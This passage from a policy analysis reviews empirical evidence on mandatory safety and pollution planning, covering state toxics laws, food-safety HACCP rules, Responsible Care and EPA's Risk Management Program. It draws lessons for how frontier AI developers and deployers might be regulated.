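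Firms may plan only as a formality. Coglianese and Crum raise this objection themselves and reply that a legal duty to plan must be backed by continuing oversight and some form of auditing. Coglianese (2024) had already conceded in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that the evidence for the long-term effect of planning rules is less clear, and that a firm may take its duties seriously at first and later treat them as paperwork. He called on regulators to build the capacity to judge how well firms are managed.

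The reply is sound, and it agrees with the two-stage model, in which planning mandates work only if the government can detect bad planning. But it makes the whole approach depend on a skilled regulator, which may not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there are no standardised external audits of frontier developers' own safety frameworks. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) is also more cautious about flexible rules in general, finding that many of them "can sometimes work, to some degree".

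HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* reports a different objection from Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute. Howell argues that risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use generative AI. This objection applies to certification as well as to planning rules, since a certifier cannot test for a hazard that nobody has imagined. A firm that keeps monitoring its system after release may catch such a harm early, but monitoring helps much less if the first case is already a disaster. Howell prefers rules specific to each use of AI, which would fall most naturally on deployers.

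*A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) predicts that management-based regulation will leave a few giant firms in control of AI. Both planning and certification have fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily, so this objection gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Flexible rules and outside approval

Variety among AI systems is a good reason to let firms write their own plans, but it is not by itself a reason to let them act on those plans before an outsider approves them. For example, fish processors in both the United States and Canada write their own HACCP plans. Canadian regulators must approve the plans in advance, while the FDA reads them only during inspections.

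Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator has more reason to approve firms' plans in advance if it cannot easily specify beforehand what an acceptable plan looks like, if firms are tempted to disguise what they find, and if firms could use the regulator's expertise. The main drawback is cost, which rises with the number of sites, and the regulator still has to inspect later. They think cost explains why the Canadian regulator approved seafood plans in advance and the FDA did not, because the Canadian regulator had more resources.

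For developers of frontier AI, these considerations mostly favour early involvement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk in a way that has a meaningful connection to actual harm as an unsettled question. Frontier developers are also few enough, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the law can deal with them without a massive short-term increase in government capacity.

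Unclear criteria are a problem for approval too. In his essay, Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough, and treats the lack of an answer as a reason to doubt performance standards. A certifier and a firm that writes its own plan would both face this question, but the firm has more to gain from deciding that a risk is low enough.

Approval can also build on the firm's own analysis. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers assess risks before training a frontier model. It adds that regulators might eventually have to approve some training runs, as they already approve rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects developers to make the case that a model is safe and agencies to keep detailed rules flexible. Its prediction that an AI scheme would necessarily be more agile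 than older approval regimes seems optimistic.

Delay is a better argument against approval. Coglianese and Crum worry that rigid rules would deny society the benefits of new uses of AI, and slow approval could do the same. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar problem at the USDA, where reviews of HACCP plans were so slow that meat plants risked either keeping old plans or using new ones unchecked for years. AI developers revise their products often, so a slow certifier would hold them back repeatedly. The certifier could reduce the delay by approving a developer's safety plan once and reviewing it again only after major changes, but it would then examine each model less thoroughly.

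Coglianese and Crum mention approval as an option for systems with a bad record. They also want oversight to be stricter where the potential harm is greater, which could justify requiring approval before anything has gone wrong. Their argument from variety works best for deployers. The uses they describe, from cars to cancer screening, differ mostly from one deployer to the next, and there are far too many deployers for a regulator to approve every plan. A regulator would have to let a hospital, for example, write its own plan and then inspect the hospital afterwards. The argument is much weaker for developers of frontier models, who are few and face hazards, such as theft, that do not depend on how deployers use the model.

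## Comparisons of firms that had to plan with firms that did not

Massachusetts firms covered by the state's planning act cut their use of toxic chemicals by 66% and their on-site releases by 92% between 1990 and 2016, according to preliminary totals in the *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview* from TURI, the state institute that helps run the programme. But Stavins and Miller found that reported releases fell by more than 45% nationally in the two decades after the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) began in 1986, and most states had no planning law. Cleaner technology, other regulations and factory closures could explain much of the fall in Massachusetts too.

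Success stories about single firms have the same weakness. A Louisiana Pacific wood products plant adopted an environmental management system, a set of internal rules for planning and checking environmental work, and found a way to recycle its wood chips. But Coglianese and Nash point out that the EPA had already sued the company over unlawful air releases. The lawsuit may have prompted both the system and the recycling.

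Researchers try to get around this problem by comparing firms that had to plan with similar firms that did not. Suppose plants in states with a planning law cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 60, while similar plants elsewhere cut theirs from 100 to 80. The first group would probably have cut 20 tonnes without the law, so this method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the other 20 to the law. It gives the right answer only if both groups' releases would have changed by the same amount without the law.

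### Fourteen states with planning laws

The main study of this kind for planning rules is Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective*. Fourteen US states adopted pollution-planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside those states. It tested whether plants under the laws released fewer pounds of toxic chemicals, did more source reduction, or reported fewer chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Source reduction means changing products, materials or processes to create less waste, rather than treating waste afterwards.

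States that pass such laws may differ from those that do not, for example because their residents care more about pollution. Bennear therefore controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, plant and parent-firm characteristics, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. Controls cannot rule out every difference, because the laws were not assigned to states at random.

As Stavins and Miller summarise the result, plants under the laws reduced their releases by 30% more than plants elsewhere. They were also much more likely to do source reduction. That is a large effect for laws that let plants choose their own measures. However, Bennear could detect the difference in releases for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

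The fade has at least two possible explanations. Plants may have made their cheap improvements in the first rounds of planning and then run out. In that case, the early gains were real and could persist even if the gap stopped growing or closed as other plants caught up. Or managers may have started to treat the plan as paperwork. The releases data are consistent with both explanations. A regulator would need to strengthen the duty to act on findings in the first case and inspect plants more closely in the second.

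The laws also required plants to file progress reports that the public could read. Stavins and Miller argue that annual reports make it possible to compare plants in the same industry, and that in theory this comparison can produce improvements like those in the data. So the 30% estimates the combined effect of planning and public reporting, and a law that let firms keep their progress private might achieve less.

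### Chemicals that dropped out of the record

Bennear's comparison depends on the releases that plants report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). These figures are often estimates, and the EPA audits only a small number of reports each year. A plant can appear cleaner just because it changed how it estimates releases. The TRI also measures releases in pounds, so a plant that replaces a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one will seem to have improved.

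A less obvious problem is the reporting threshold. In Massachusetts, a plant must normally report a solvent if it uses 11,000 pounds of it, but not if it uses 9,500 pounds. If a plant cuts its use from 11,000 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases fall to zero, even though it may still be releasing nearly as much as before.

Bennear estimated in *What do we really know* (2008) that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Sorting plants into four equal groups by their reported releases could put up to 45% of them in the wrong group. The calculation is in an earlier version of the study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

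Massachusetts data make the calculation possible because the state collects figures on chemical use as well as releases, and invites plants to explain why they have stopped reporting a chemical. Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases. They gave a reason in about a third of those cases. Two-thirds of the reasons were that the plant still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold. Plants close to the threshold were the most likely to give this reason, so Bennear could predict the reason for plants that left the question blank.

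The hard part was guessing how much these plants went on releasing. The state's published totals in effect count those releases as zero, and on that basis releases on and off the site fell by 54% from 1991 to 1999. If each plant instead kept releasing as much as it had last reported, the fall was only 31%. If unreported releases shrank as fast as reported ones, it was 36%. The "up to 40%" comes from the gap between 54% and 31%.

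That figure is a worst case. When Bennear counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold, the missing releases explained at most 15% of the decline. Even on the most pessimistic assumption, on-site releases fell by at least 43% between 1990 and 1999. The worst case can't be dismissed, though, because some plants that dropped below the threshold later came back above it, and on average they then reported somewhat higher releases than before. But these plants may differ from those that stayed below it.

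The Massachusetts study does not overturn the result for the 14 states. Plants everywhere can fall below a reporting threshold, so the error largely cancels out in a comparison unless planning laws make plants fall below it more often. They might well, because a plant that reduces its use far enough can escape the planning duty along with the reporting duty. Bennear suggests checking for this by treating the number of chemicals that plants report as a separate outcome. If a law reduces releases without reducing the number of chemicals reported, the improvement is probably real.

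Bennear's 2007 study made that check and found effects on releases and source reduction, but none on the number of chemicals. This makes the 30% figure more credible than the raw trend in Massachusetts, although the check cannot correct for careless estimates or switches to more toxic substances.

The thresholds also leave out releases from plants that have never had to report. In 2001 the EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting lead or lead compounds rose from 1,997 to 8,444 in a year, and reported releases rose by 19%. About half the increase in releases came from plants that had not reported lead the year before. A study based on the earlier data would have left out most of the 8,444 plants.

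### What plants did with their plans

In the Massachusetts survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out some of their planned projects, but the survey had no comparison group. Other accounts from inside the programme are mixed. In the survey behind *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark*, plants said the most common benefits were more management attention to environmental practices, better worker health and safety, and financial savings. The obstacles they cited most were technical problems, cost, worries about product quality and customer demands. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed the licensed planners who certify the plans and concluded in *Low Hanging Fruit* that planning had produced only limited change.

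These findings are consistent with each other if most plants are in Coglianese and Lazer's Scenario B, where firms carry out the profitable projects in their plans but not the rest.

In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues used TRI data on 334,000 source reduction projects at 21,550 plants between 1991 and 2012. They compared releases of each targeted chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same plant and, separately, with releases of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. They estimated that the average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changes to raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect.

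This helps explain Bennear's result, because plants under planning laws did more of these projects and the projects seem to work. The estimate of the projects' effect may be too high, though. Managers may target chemicals they already expect to use less. A plant that replaces one listed chemical with another also raises its releases of the second, so comparing chemicals within the plant overstates the project's effect.

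Records that plants do not write themselves show less favourable results. *Impact of Government-Sponsored Pollution Prevention Practices on Environmental Compliance and Enforcement* (Sam 2009) covers violations of environmental law at 1,424 plants belonging to large American companies from 1991 to 2004. Plants that voluntarily adopted pollution-prevention practices had fewer violations in three industries and more in two. Changes to procedures, such as regular leak inspections or better maintenance schedules, reduced violations across industries, but new equipment and new materials did not.

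Sam suggests that costly equipment can take money and staff away from compliance with other rules. Most TRI chemicals had no direct legal limit on their release, so a plant could improve its TRI figures while neglecting pollutants that were legally limited. The study also found that regulators took fewer enforcement actions against plants that had adopted practices involving new procedures or equipment. Leniency can be a fair reward for effort, but it is a problem if a firm gets less scrutiny for a programme that does little.

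### Where regulators could check the reports

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes. Thirty-eight states had adopted one, and the programmes variously offered technical help, training, grants or awards, or charged filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Few of these features amount to a duty to plan, so the study is better evidence about the policies that accompany a planning mandate than about the mandate itself.

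Bui followed 7,157 manufacturing plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and counted only chemicals whose reporting rules had not changed. Average releases were 39% lower after a state adopted a programme than before. After controlling for the general trend and for fixed differences between plants, Bui estimated that the programmes reduced releases by only 11.5% to 12.4%, so most of the drop would have happened without them.

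The same paper attributes reductions of 65% to 76% to a federal pollution-prevention law of 1990. That estimate deserves little weight because the law applied to every plant at once. There were no plants outside it to compare, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed around 1990. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), a revised version of the study, does not list this estimate among its main findings and puts the effect of the state programmes at 11% to 15%.

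The results for fees and penalties show the importance of verification. A penalty for failing to report had little effect on reported releases of most chemicals, and lowered them only for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which Bui thinks may reflect a change in how plants reported rather than in how much they polluted. So where nobody can check a report, a rise or fall in reported harm may come from a change in how honestly firms report.

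Bui and Kapon report that technical help worked only for chemicals that no stricter rule covered. It made no measurable difference for substances regulated under the Clean Air Act, which make up about half of TRI releases by weight. This is some reason to expect soft programmes to do more where strict regulation is missing than where it exists, but it does not show that they achieve as much as strict regulation would.

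Bui and Kapon also found that the programmes had larger effects when more plants in the same industry in other states had access to information-based programmes. Knowledge about cleaner methods seems to spread within industries more than between neighbouring states. If plants outside a programme learn from those inside it, comparing the two groups will understate the programme's effect. Bennear's estimate could be too low for the same reason.

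### A rule on customers that reached the makers

Most of these studies test whether a rule changes the firm it applies to. Stavins and Miller's project also covered a case in which rules on a product's users changed the industry that made it. Chlorine manufacturers could use either of two old technologies, mercury cells and diaphragm cells, or the cleaner membrane cells. The researchers used plant-level data from 1976 to 2001 to find out why the industry moved to membrane cells.

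Rules on industries that used chlorine, particularly paper and organic chemicals, sped up the change in technology by reducing demand for chlorine, which led plants with the older technologies to close. Regulation did not lead existing plants to convert. Having to report to the TRI made no difference to whether a chlorine plant converted or shut down.

The case suggests that pressure on users can affect a producer they do not control. But the paper mills were responding to direct regulation of their use of chlorine, not to a duty to write plans, and they influenced the producers by buying less. Stavins and Miller say the effect may be fairly specific to chlorine. Because chlorine is dangerous to transport, its makers tend to build near their customers and cannot easily find others. A company that sells an AI model over the internet depends much less on any one group of buyers.

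### Juice

Food safety offers a more direct test of planning because researchers can count illnesses instead of relying on firms' own reports. In 2001 the FDA ordered juice processors to adopt HACCP plans, after a 1996 outbreak of *E. coli* from unpasteurised apple juice killed a child. The rule took effect in stages between 2002 and 2004, starting with the largest firms.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented roughly 460 to 510 juice-linked illnesses a year. The narrow range makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because juice outbreaks are uncommon and investigators trace only a small share of illnesses to a particular food, so one large outbreak can greatly change the total for a year. Before the rule, some producers had also begun to pasteurise after the 1996 outbreak,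 and from 1998 the FDA required warning labels on untreated juice. Both changes would have reduced illness without any HACCP plan.

Even if the rule caused the whole reduction, planning may not have been the only reason. The juice rule also requires processors to reduce the most relevant germ in juice at least 100,000-fold, however carefully they have studied their hazards. The result is therefore good evidence for a plan combined with a measurable safety requirement, but weaker evidence for a plan alone.

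### Responsible Care

In the chemical industry, by contrast, the main trade association for years required plans without much outside checking. It created Responsible Care in the late 1980s, partly to repair the industry's reputation after Bhopal. Members had to identify what could cause accidents at their plants, write an emergency plan, train employees and explain the risks to people living nearby. Coglianese and Nash note that the programme did not prescribe any particular technology or level of safety. In 2003 the association began requiring members to adopt management systems that outsiders certify, so studies of earlier years largely describe the programme without that check.

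King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared pollution by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with pollution by other chemical firms. They found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They attribute this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let firms join and share in the programme's good reputation while changing little.

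A simple comparison of members with non-members could mislead, because firms choose whether to join, and a company with a poor record has more reason to want the programme's good name. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and also weighted releases by toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001, relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The data again come from the TRI, but its faults seem unlikely to make members look worse than they were, unless members reported more honestly.

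*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. To account for firms choosing whether to join, the paper used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some firms more likely to become members. This method assumes that the pressure affected accidents only through membership, which is open to doubt because a firm expecting environmental inspectors may also maintain its valves better.

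If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that firms have their own motives to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and stops production, whereas toxic releases below the legal limit cost the firm little. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this pattern.

Planning can also improve paperwork without reducing accidents. Coglianese and Nash describe a study which found that British plants with environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar plants without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Other studies in their review, including several of American factories, found lower emissions at firms with such systems. Most of those firms had adopted the systems voluntarily, so they may have been better managed from the start. In a separate paper, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving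 Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2005), Coglianese and Nash judged that such strategies deserve serious consideration but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be "the mainstay of society's approach to environmental protection".

The accident study counted events that were common enough to compare, at around four a year per 100 plants without the programme. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are too rare for this method. Suppose a catastrophe strikes a given plant once in 100,000 years, and researchers follow 31,000 plants, as many as Bennear did, for a decade. If no plant had a plan, they would expect about three catastrophes. If half the plants had plans that halved the risk, the expected numbers would be roughly 0.8 in that half and 1.6 in the other. Chance could easily produce one disaster in either group, or none in both, so the comparison would not show whether the plans worked.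 Evidence on disasters that rare has to come from investigations of the few that have happened.

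## Trends in food contamination and chemical accidents after planning became mandatory

Bennear could compare states with and without pollution-planning laws because most states had none. Researchers could not do the same for the two largest federal planning rules, since by January 2000 the USDA's HACCP rule covered every federally inspected meat and poultry plant, and EPA's Risk Management Program (RMP) covered every facility that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical. They have therefore mostly compared each industry with its own past. Such comparisons can't separate a rule's effect from the effects of other changes in the same years, such as new equipment and customers' demands, so they are better evidence of how outcomes changed than of whether the rule caused the change.

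### Salmonella before and after HACCP

*Salmonella*, a group of bacteria that causes food poisoning, is the hazard with the longest record. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has tested for it in meat and poultry plants since 1998. Before the rule, 20% of broilers (young chickens raised for meat) carried it, compared with 10.2% in the first round of testing, from 1998 to 2000.

*The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009), a report from the USDA's Economic Research Service, gives the FSIS figures for seven products. The table shows the share of samples that tested positive.

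| Product | Before the 1996 rule | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler carcasses | 20.0% | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Hog carcasses | 8.7% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Cow and bull carcasses | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Steer and heifer carcasses | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Ground chicken | 44.6% | 13.8% | 32.4% |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 25.7% | 23.2% |

Contamination had fallen in all seven products by 2000. It fell by fewer percentage points in beef and pork because they were less contaminated to begin with. The ground chicken figures are weak evidence because they come from only about five sets of samples a year. After 2000, ground beef kept improving, but broilers had lost about two-thirds of their gain by 2005.

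FSIS cautioned that comparing these shares over time is not statistically valid, because weather, season and location all affect contamination. Those factors could easily produce a change of one or two percentage points, but they seem less likely to explain a halving.

Two FSIS scientists, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, estimated how many illnesses the cleaner chicken had prevented, using a statistical model that combined the carcass figures with public health surveillance data. According to NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, they found that contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and estimated that this prevented at least 190,000 cases of salmonellosis in 2000 compared with 1995. Contamination rose at one point after 2000 but was 13% lower in 2007 than in 2000, and the resulting change in illness was not statistically significant.

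Other accounts, including Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken*, treat the 190,000 as a total for 1996 to 2000, which would make the yearly gain much smaller. Any such estimate is rough because most people with mild salmonellosis never get tested. According to the same article, laboratories confirm about 40,000 cases a year in the United States, but the true number may be 30 or more times higher.

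The model estimates how much illness fell as contamination fell. It does not test whether HACCP plans caused the fall in contamination.

### Plans and government tests in the same rule

The main difficulty is that the 1996 rule not only required plans but also had FSIS test each plant's products for *Salmonella* and compare the results with a performance standard. *Food-safety test performance and public disclosure* (Ollinger, Bovay and colleagues, 2015) describes the test for chicken, in which inspectors took 51 samples and the plant passed if no more than 12 were positive. A plant that failed had to change its controls and face another set of tests. After repeated failures, FSIS could suspend inspection, which would stop the plant from shipping meat across state lines.

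So a plant manager in 1998 had two new reasons to care about *Salmonella*. The plant had to have a plan, and an outsider measured the result and could stop production. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that plans will achieve little in a Scenario D industry like this one unless someone checks that they are carried out, and the tests were a direct check. The before-and-after figures measure the combined effect of planning, testing and the threat of a shutdown.

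The standard was not very demanding, because FSIS had based it on the contamination it found before the rule. A plant with a true contamination rate of exactly 20% would average about ten positives in 51 samples and pass about four times out of five. By the end of 1999, FSIS had tested about 2,050 plants across all products. Roughly 100 failed the first set and 22 failed the second. The low failure rate could mean that plants improved before the inspectors arrived, or that the test was easy to pass.

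Ollinger and Moore tried to separate the effect of required procedures from that of managers' own choices. They compared plants in 2000, using FSIS records of how well each plant carried out its required tasks and data on its equipment and contracts. They estimated how much the share of positive samples would change if each factor changed by 20%. Managers' own actions, such as buying equipment that kills bacteria with steam, accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction in positive samples. Required procedures accounted for about one-third, although in a quarter of the plants they accounted for half or more.

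The one-third isn't the share due to HACCP plans alone, because the required procedures also included cleaning duties that the government had imposed decades earlier. The two-thirds isn't what the market would have achieved by itself, because the study left out the performance standard, and a manager may have bought the steam equipment to pass the government's tests. Every plant had a HACCP plan by early 2000, so the study compares plants that carried out their required tasks well with plants that did so badly, and the better plants may simply have had better managers.

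The study attributes nearly half of the improvement from managers' own actions to contracts with large customers rather than to the rule. After an outbreak linked to the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed three people in the early 1990s, large restaurant and grocery chains began to require stricter safety measures from their suppliers in return for higher prices or guaranteed orders. Chicken plants had also started to install chlorine rinses and better scalding equipment by 1992, after bad publicity about *Salmonella*. Some of the fall between 1995 and 2000 would probably have happened without any new rule.

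Restaurant chains, like AI deployers, sell a product whose main ingredient comes from a company they do not run. The chains could influence their suppliers because they bought enough meat to set the terms. A single hospital deploying a frontier model is unlikely to have that power over its developer.

### The Supreme Beef ruling

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef it bought from slaughterhouses, ran the only plant that failed all three sets of tests in the first two years. FSIS moved to suspend inspection there, and the company sued. In December 2001, a federal appeals court ruled for Supreme Beef, ending the threat of suspension for plants that failed the tests.

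The court reasoned that *Salmonella* in raw meat does not by itself make the meat unfit for sale, since ordinary cooking kills it. The law let the government act against meat that a plant had made unsafe through insanitary conditions. But the *Salmonella* in Supreme Beef's products could have been in the meat when it arrived, so a high test result did not prove that the plant was dirty. FSIS could keep testing, but it could no longer shut a plant just for failing the standard.

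After the ruling, the government could still require a plant to plan for contamination from its suppliers, but could not punish the plant for how much contamination those suppliers passed on. A hospital could similarly argue that it should not be punished for a flaw in a model it had bought. Contamination often begins before animals reach the slaughterhouse, and Pew Charitable Trusts, which reviewed the standards, pointed out that no rule required chicken farms to control *Salmonella*. Pew also concluded that making the standards enforceable might take an act of Congress.

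The Consumer Federation of America's *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018) found that plants were still not being shut down for failing the Salmonella standard. By then FSIS relied mainly on publicity, and it had defended publishing plants' results by saying that failure otherwise had no "significant consequences".

The ruling may not explain the rise in contaminated broilers between 2000 and 2005, because *Salmonella* contamination kept falling after 2001 in ground beef, the product in the case. One likely reason for that fall is that the ruling did not affect FSIS's ban on any detectable amount of *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef, and many of the measures that control *E. coli* O157:H7 also reduce *Salmonella*.

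Contamination of broilers started to fall again when FSIS changed how it graded plants. In 2006 it replaced its pass-or-fail letters with three categories, and reserved the best for plants with no more than six positive samples out of 51 in each of two consecutive sets. The share of positive samples fell from 16.3% in 2005 to 10.5% in 2006 and 8.5% in 2007, according to FSIS's *Poultry Slaughter Tech Report*. In March 2008 FSIS began to publish the names of plants outside the top category.

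Ollinger and colleagues studied 841 yearly records from chicken plants between 2006 and 2012, controlling for differences such as plant size and age. They concluded that publishing plants' names led to a substantial further drop in *Salmonella* from 2008 to 2010, which let FSIS cut the permitted number of positives from 12 to 5 in 2011. This is also before-and-after evidence, because FSIS changed the policy for every plant at once. Some of the improvement came before FSIS published any names, perhaps because plants expected publication.

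Every plant had a HACCP plan in 2000, 2005 and 2007, but the share of broiler samples that tested positive rose from 9.1% to 16.3% and then fell to 8.5%. The duty to plan did not change, so it cannot explain the rise and fall. It may still have kept contamination below the 20% of the early 1990s, but we cannot tell from the data whether it did.

### Cleaner chicken, but about as much illness

Contamination has continued to fall. FSIS later set a standard for chicken parts such as legs and wings, and the share of contaminated parts fell by 75% between 2012 and 2020. The drop was far larger than FSIS had predicted, and Food Safety Magazine reported that the agency also suspected other causes, including pressure from retailers, better animal husbandry and a programme that allowed plants to run faster processing lines.

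Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, compared more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took between 2000 and 2018 with about 100,000 samples from shops. They found that contamination fell overall, but the size and direction of the change varied between products and over time. They concluded that they could not identify the causes from the data.

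FSIS (2024) reported a 50% fall in contaminated poultry since the performance standards began, but the number of people who get ill from *Salmonella* in poultry has stayed roughly steady. The standards may have measured the wrong thing. The test records whether a sample contains any *Salmonella*, but not how much or which type, and some types rarely make people ill. A plant could pass by cleaning up its lightly contaminated birds while the few heavily contaminated ones continued to cause most of the illness.

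Williams and Ebel's 190,000 figure calls for caution because it depends on illness falling substantially when contamination does, and contamination later halved with little visible effect on illness. The early fall may have removed more dangerous contamination than the later one did, but the tests did not record the amounts or types needed to check this.

### Salmonella policy since 2024

In 2024, FSIS tried to regain the power to enforce a limit. It began with raw breaded stuffed chicken, which had caused outbreaks and can look cooked when it is not. In May, the agency declared this product unfit for sale if it contained at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one living bacterium) of *Salmonella* per gram.

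In August 2024, FSIS proposed a similar rule for raw chicken and turkey in general. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* reports that the rule would have barred the sale of poultry with more than ten units of Salmonella per gram, or with any detectable amount of the most dangerous types. This would have addressed both weaknesses of the older tests. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) states that the agency, by then under a new administration, withdrew the proposal on April 25, 2025.

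The limit for breaded stuffed chicken formally remains, but FSIS has delayed testing for it. Testing was due to start in May 2025, then in November 2025, and FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) postponed it again without setting a new date. The reason was a measurement problem. In a government study of the planned method, a sample with 0.9 units per gram, just under the limit, had a 75% chance of failing, and a sample with 0.5 units had a 40% chance. FSIS had previously tested only for whether a germ was present, never for a set quantity in raw poultry.

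The delay was still in place in June 2026, when Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) asked the agency to release its data on a commercial test kit that the 2024 decision had identified as accurate. The false positives support Coglianese and Lazer's point that contamination is hard to measure, but they are a weaker argument for having no limit at all, because FSIS could test more samples or find a better method.

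The newest federal effort gives plans a larger role. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot for raw poultry plants that FSIS announced in June 2026. A plant can join by measuring *Salmonella* at several points along its processing line (biomapping) or by adding a tested control point for *Salmonella* to its HACCP plan. In return, FSIS will consider letting the plant sample carcasses on a different schedule. The agency will judge the plant's record over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52, so a sudden deterioration would show up sooner.

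ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* adds that FSIS wants future tests to measure the quantity of *Salmonella* and focus on the most dangerous types. The pilot could produce the data needed to set a good limit. Three decades after the government began to require plans, there is still no *Salmonella* limit above which ordinary raw chicken is illegal to sell.

### Accidents at chemical plants

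The best evidence on RMP comes from the accident histories that facilities file with EPA. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), a joint project of the Wharton business school and EPA, analysed the first two waves of filings and compared them for 10,446 facilities that filed in both. The five-year histories filed in 1999 and 2000 mostly describe the period before facilities had to comply, and those filed in 2004 and 2005 describe the period after.

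These facilities reported significantly fewer accidents in the second period, even though they held larger quantities of dangerous chemicals than before, relative to the rule's thresholds. But the number of accidents with consequences outside the plant, such as injured neighbours or an evacuation, did not fall. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in accidents that injured employees and contractors. The severity of the accidents did not change significantly on any measure.

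The comparison shows no improvement for the public, whom RMP is meant to protect. The gain was among workers, whom PSM already protected. Kleindorfer and colleagues think the RMP rule may have had its intended effect for people on the site, but this is one of several possible explanations they list. Another is that the gain was part of a general trend, since workplace injury rates fell across American industry in the same years, including in businesses that no chemical rule covered.

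Chemical industry groups cite a larger improvement, a fall of about 80% in accidents since the programme began. This figure has no comparison group either. The accident count also falls when facilities leave the programme, and many have left. The number of facilities filing dropped from 15,145 in the first wave to 12,065 in the second.

EPA agrees that the rule works, but has also found that serious accidents continue. When it tightened the rule in 2017, it counted more than 1,500 accidents at covered facilities over ten years, with nearly 60 deaths. A rule can prevent many accidents and still leave a large number, but a count of the accidents that happened doesn't measure how many the plans prevented.

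### What the accident records leave out

Facilities report their own accidents, as they do their toxic releases. A small leak that sends one worker to a clinic is easier to leave out than an explosion that kills someone, and a drop in such small accidents accounts for most of the measured decline. Kleindorfer and colleagues say that some facilities that should have filed may not have, despite EPA's enforcement. Facilities also interpreted the questions quite differently, including how to calculate the amount of a chemical on site.

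The comparison also covers only the 10,446 facilities that filed twice and were still registered at the end of 2005. A plant that closed after a bad accident in 2001 would have filed only in the first wave, so its accident would be excluded. This could make the later period look safer than it was. However, comparing the same facilities prevents a change in the mix of plants from producing a false trend.

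Many firms stopped being covered by the rule because they stored less of a listed chemical or switched to a safer one. For example, some water treatment plants replaced chlorine gas with another disinfectant. A smaller stock usually reduces the danger because less gas can escape at once. The rule may therefore have worked partly by giving firms a reason to avoid having to plan. But Kleindorfer and colleagues warn against reading the drop in filings as a real fall in hazard, because of gaps in registration.

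Because the worst accidents are rare, a single one can also strongly affect the average severity. EPA's *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, the agency's summary of the study, describes a "Texas City effect", named after a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas that had this effect on the average for all reported accidents. Suppose 200 accidents in one period injure one person each, and 200 in the next do the same, except that one of them injures 180 people. The average rises from 1 to about 1.9 injuries per accident, although the other 199 accidents are no worse. If that accident had happened a year after the period ended, the average would have stayed at 1.

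For this reason, the finding that severity did not fall is weak evidence that the rule failed to reduce it. The same problem also weakens EPA's 2026 case for removing some of the newer RMP requirements, because with records like these the agency would probably have lacked data showing fewer accidents even if the requirements had worked.

### Minor injuries as a guide to disasters

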